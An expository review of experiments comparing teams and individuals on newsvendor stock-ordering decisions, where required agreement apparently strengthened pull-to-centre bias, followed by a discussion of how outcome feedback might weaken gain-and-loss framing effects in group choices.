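In *Team Decision Making in Operations Management*, Li, Beil and Leider expected teams to order better than individuals, because teams often do better on problems with a right answer. Participants first made three ordering decisions alone. Then 64 participants continued alone, while 66 pairs discussed each order by text chat and had to agree. Everyone saw demand and profit after each of six further rounds. The product had a low margin, and the best order was always 45 units below average demand.

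The pull-to-centre effect was stronger in teams, which ordered only 7.5 units below average demand, while individuals ordered 14 units below it. Neither teams nor individuals improved noticeably, but six rounds are far too few to show whether teams learn more slowly.

If each pair had simply followed one member at random, teams would have ordered about as well as individuals. They may have done worse because they were reluctant to depart from the average. Suppose half of individuals order 28 units below average demand and half order the average, for a mean reduction of 14. If a pair orders less than the average only when both members want to, a quarter of pairs will do so, and the mean reduction will be 7. This hypothetical example shows how requiring agreement can strengthen a bias when the biased answer is the easiest one to agree on.

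The chats offer some support for this. Teams often mentioned average demand, but didn't agree on which way to adjust from it. Many worked out a strategy, but this didn't improve their orders. Li and colleagues conclude that the condition for "truth wins" did not hold, because the right answer was too hard to demonstrate for one member to persuade the other. Another version of the abstract of *Team Decision Making in Operations Management* puts more emphasis on conflicting arguments that pulled teams in different directions.

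Other experiments have not found that teams do worse. Gavirneni and Xia (2009), in *Anchor Selection and Group Dynamics in Newsvendor Decisions*, report that groups of three made fewer errors than individuals when both received several pieces of information to start from. In Wu and Seidmann's *Are groups better than individuals at making decisions?* (2015), contestants in a tournament learned the winning order after each round. According to Li and colleagues, teams did slightly better than individuals in one of the study's four treatments and about the same in the rest. Seeing a successful order may give a team something concrete to agree on, which Li and colleagues' pairs lacked. The evidence doesn't show that teams generally order better or worse than individuals.

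### Framed group choices with results

The experiments discussed here do not show whether seeing results weakens the effect of gain and loss wording on a group. In the main experiments on framing in groups, Milch and colleagues' teams and Kertzer and colleagues' chat groups never learned how the programme they chose had turned out. The stock-ordering teams did see results, but they all read the same description of the problem. Sutter's investment teams come closer to a test of this because the reporting period acted as a kind of frame, but nobody described the bet to them as a gain or a loss.

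A direct test would give individuals and groups the same framed choice over many rounds, with and without results. Telling a group after each round that 400 people died would renew the loss frame, while reporting both the saved and the dead might reveal that the two descriptions match. Separately varying how the results are worded would show whether people learn from the outcomes or from seeing the outcome described both ways. The number of groups would still limit precision, because 1,200 choices from 40 groups making 30 choices each would come from only 40 independent sources.

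In the original disease problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so people can't learn from the results which is better. But the risky programme saves nobody in two thirds of rounds, so people who rely on the last result or two might move towards the sure option in both frames. The framing effect would then shrink even if nobody had noticed the wording.

If one programme were better on average, people could learn this from feedback, but only slowly. Suppose the risky programme had a 30% chance of saving all 600 people, for an average of 180, while the sure programme saved 200. Even with complete records of both, it would take about 500 rounds before the sure programme was 95% likely to have saved more people in total. An organisation that faces such a choice a few times a decade can't expect to learn from its results that the wording led it to choose the worse option.
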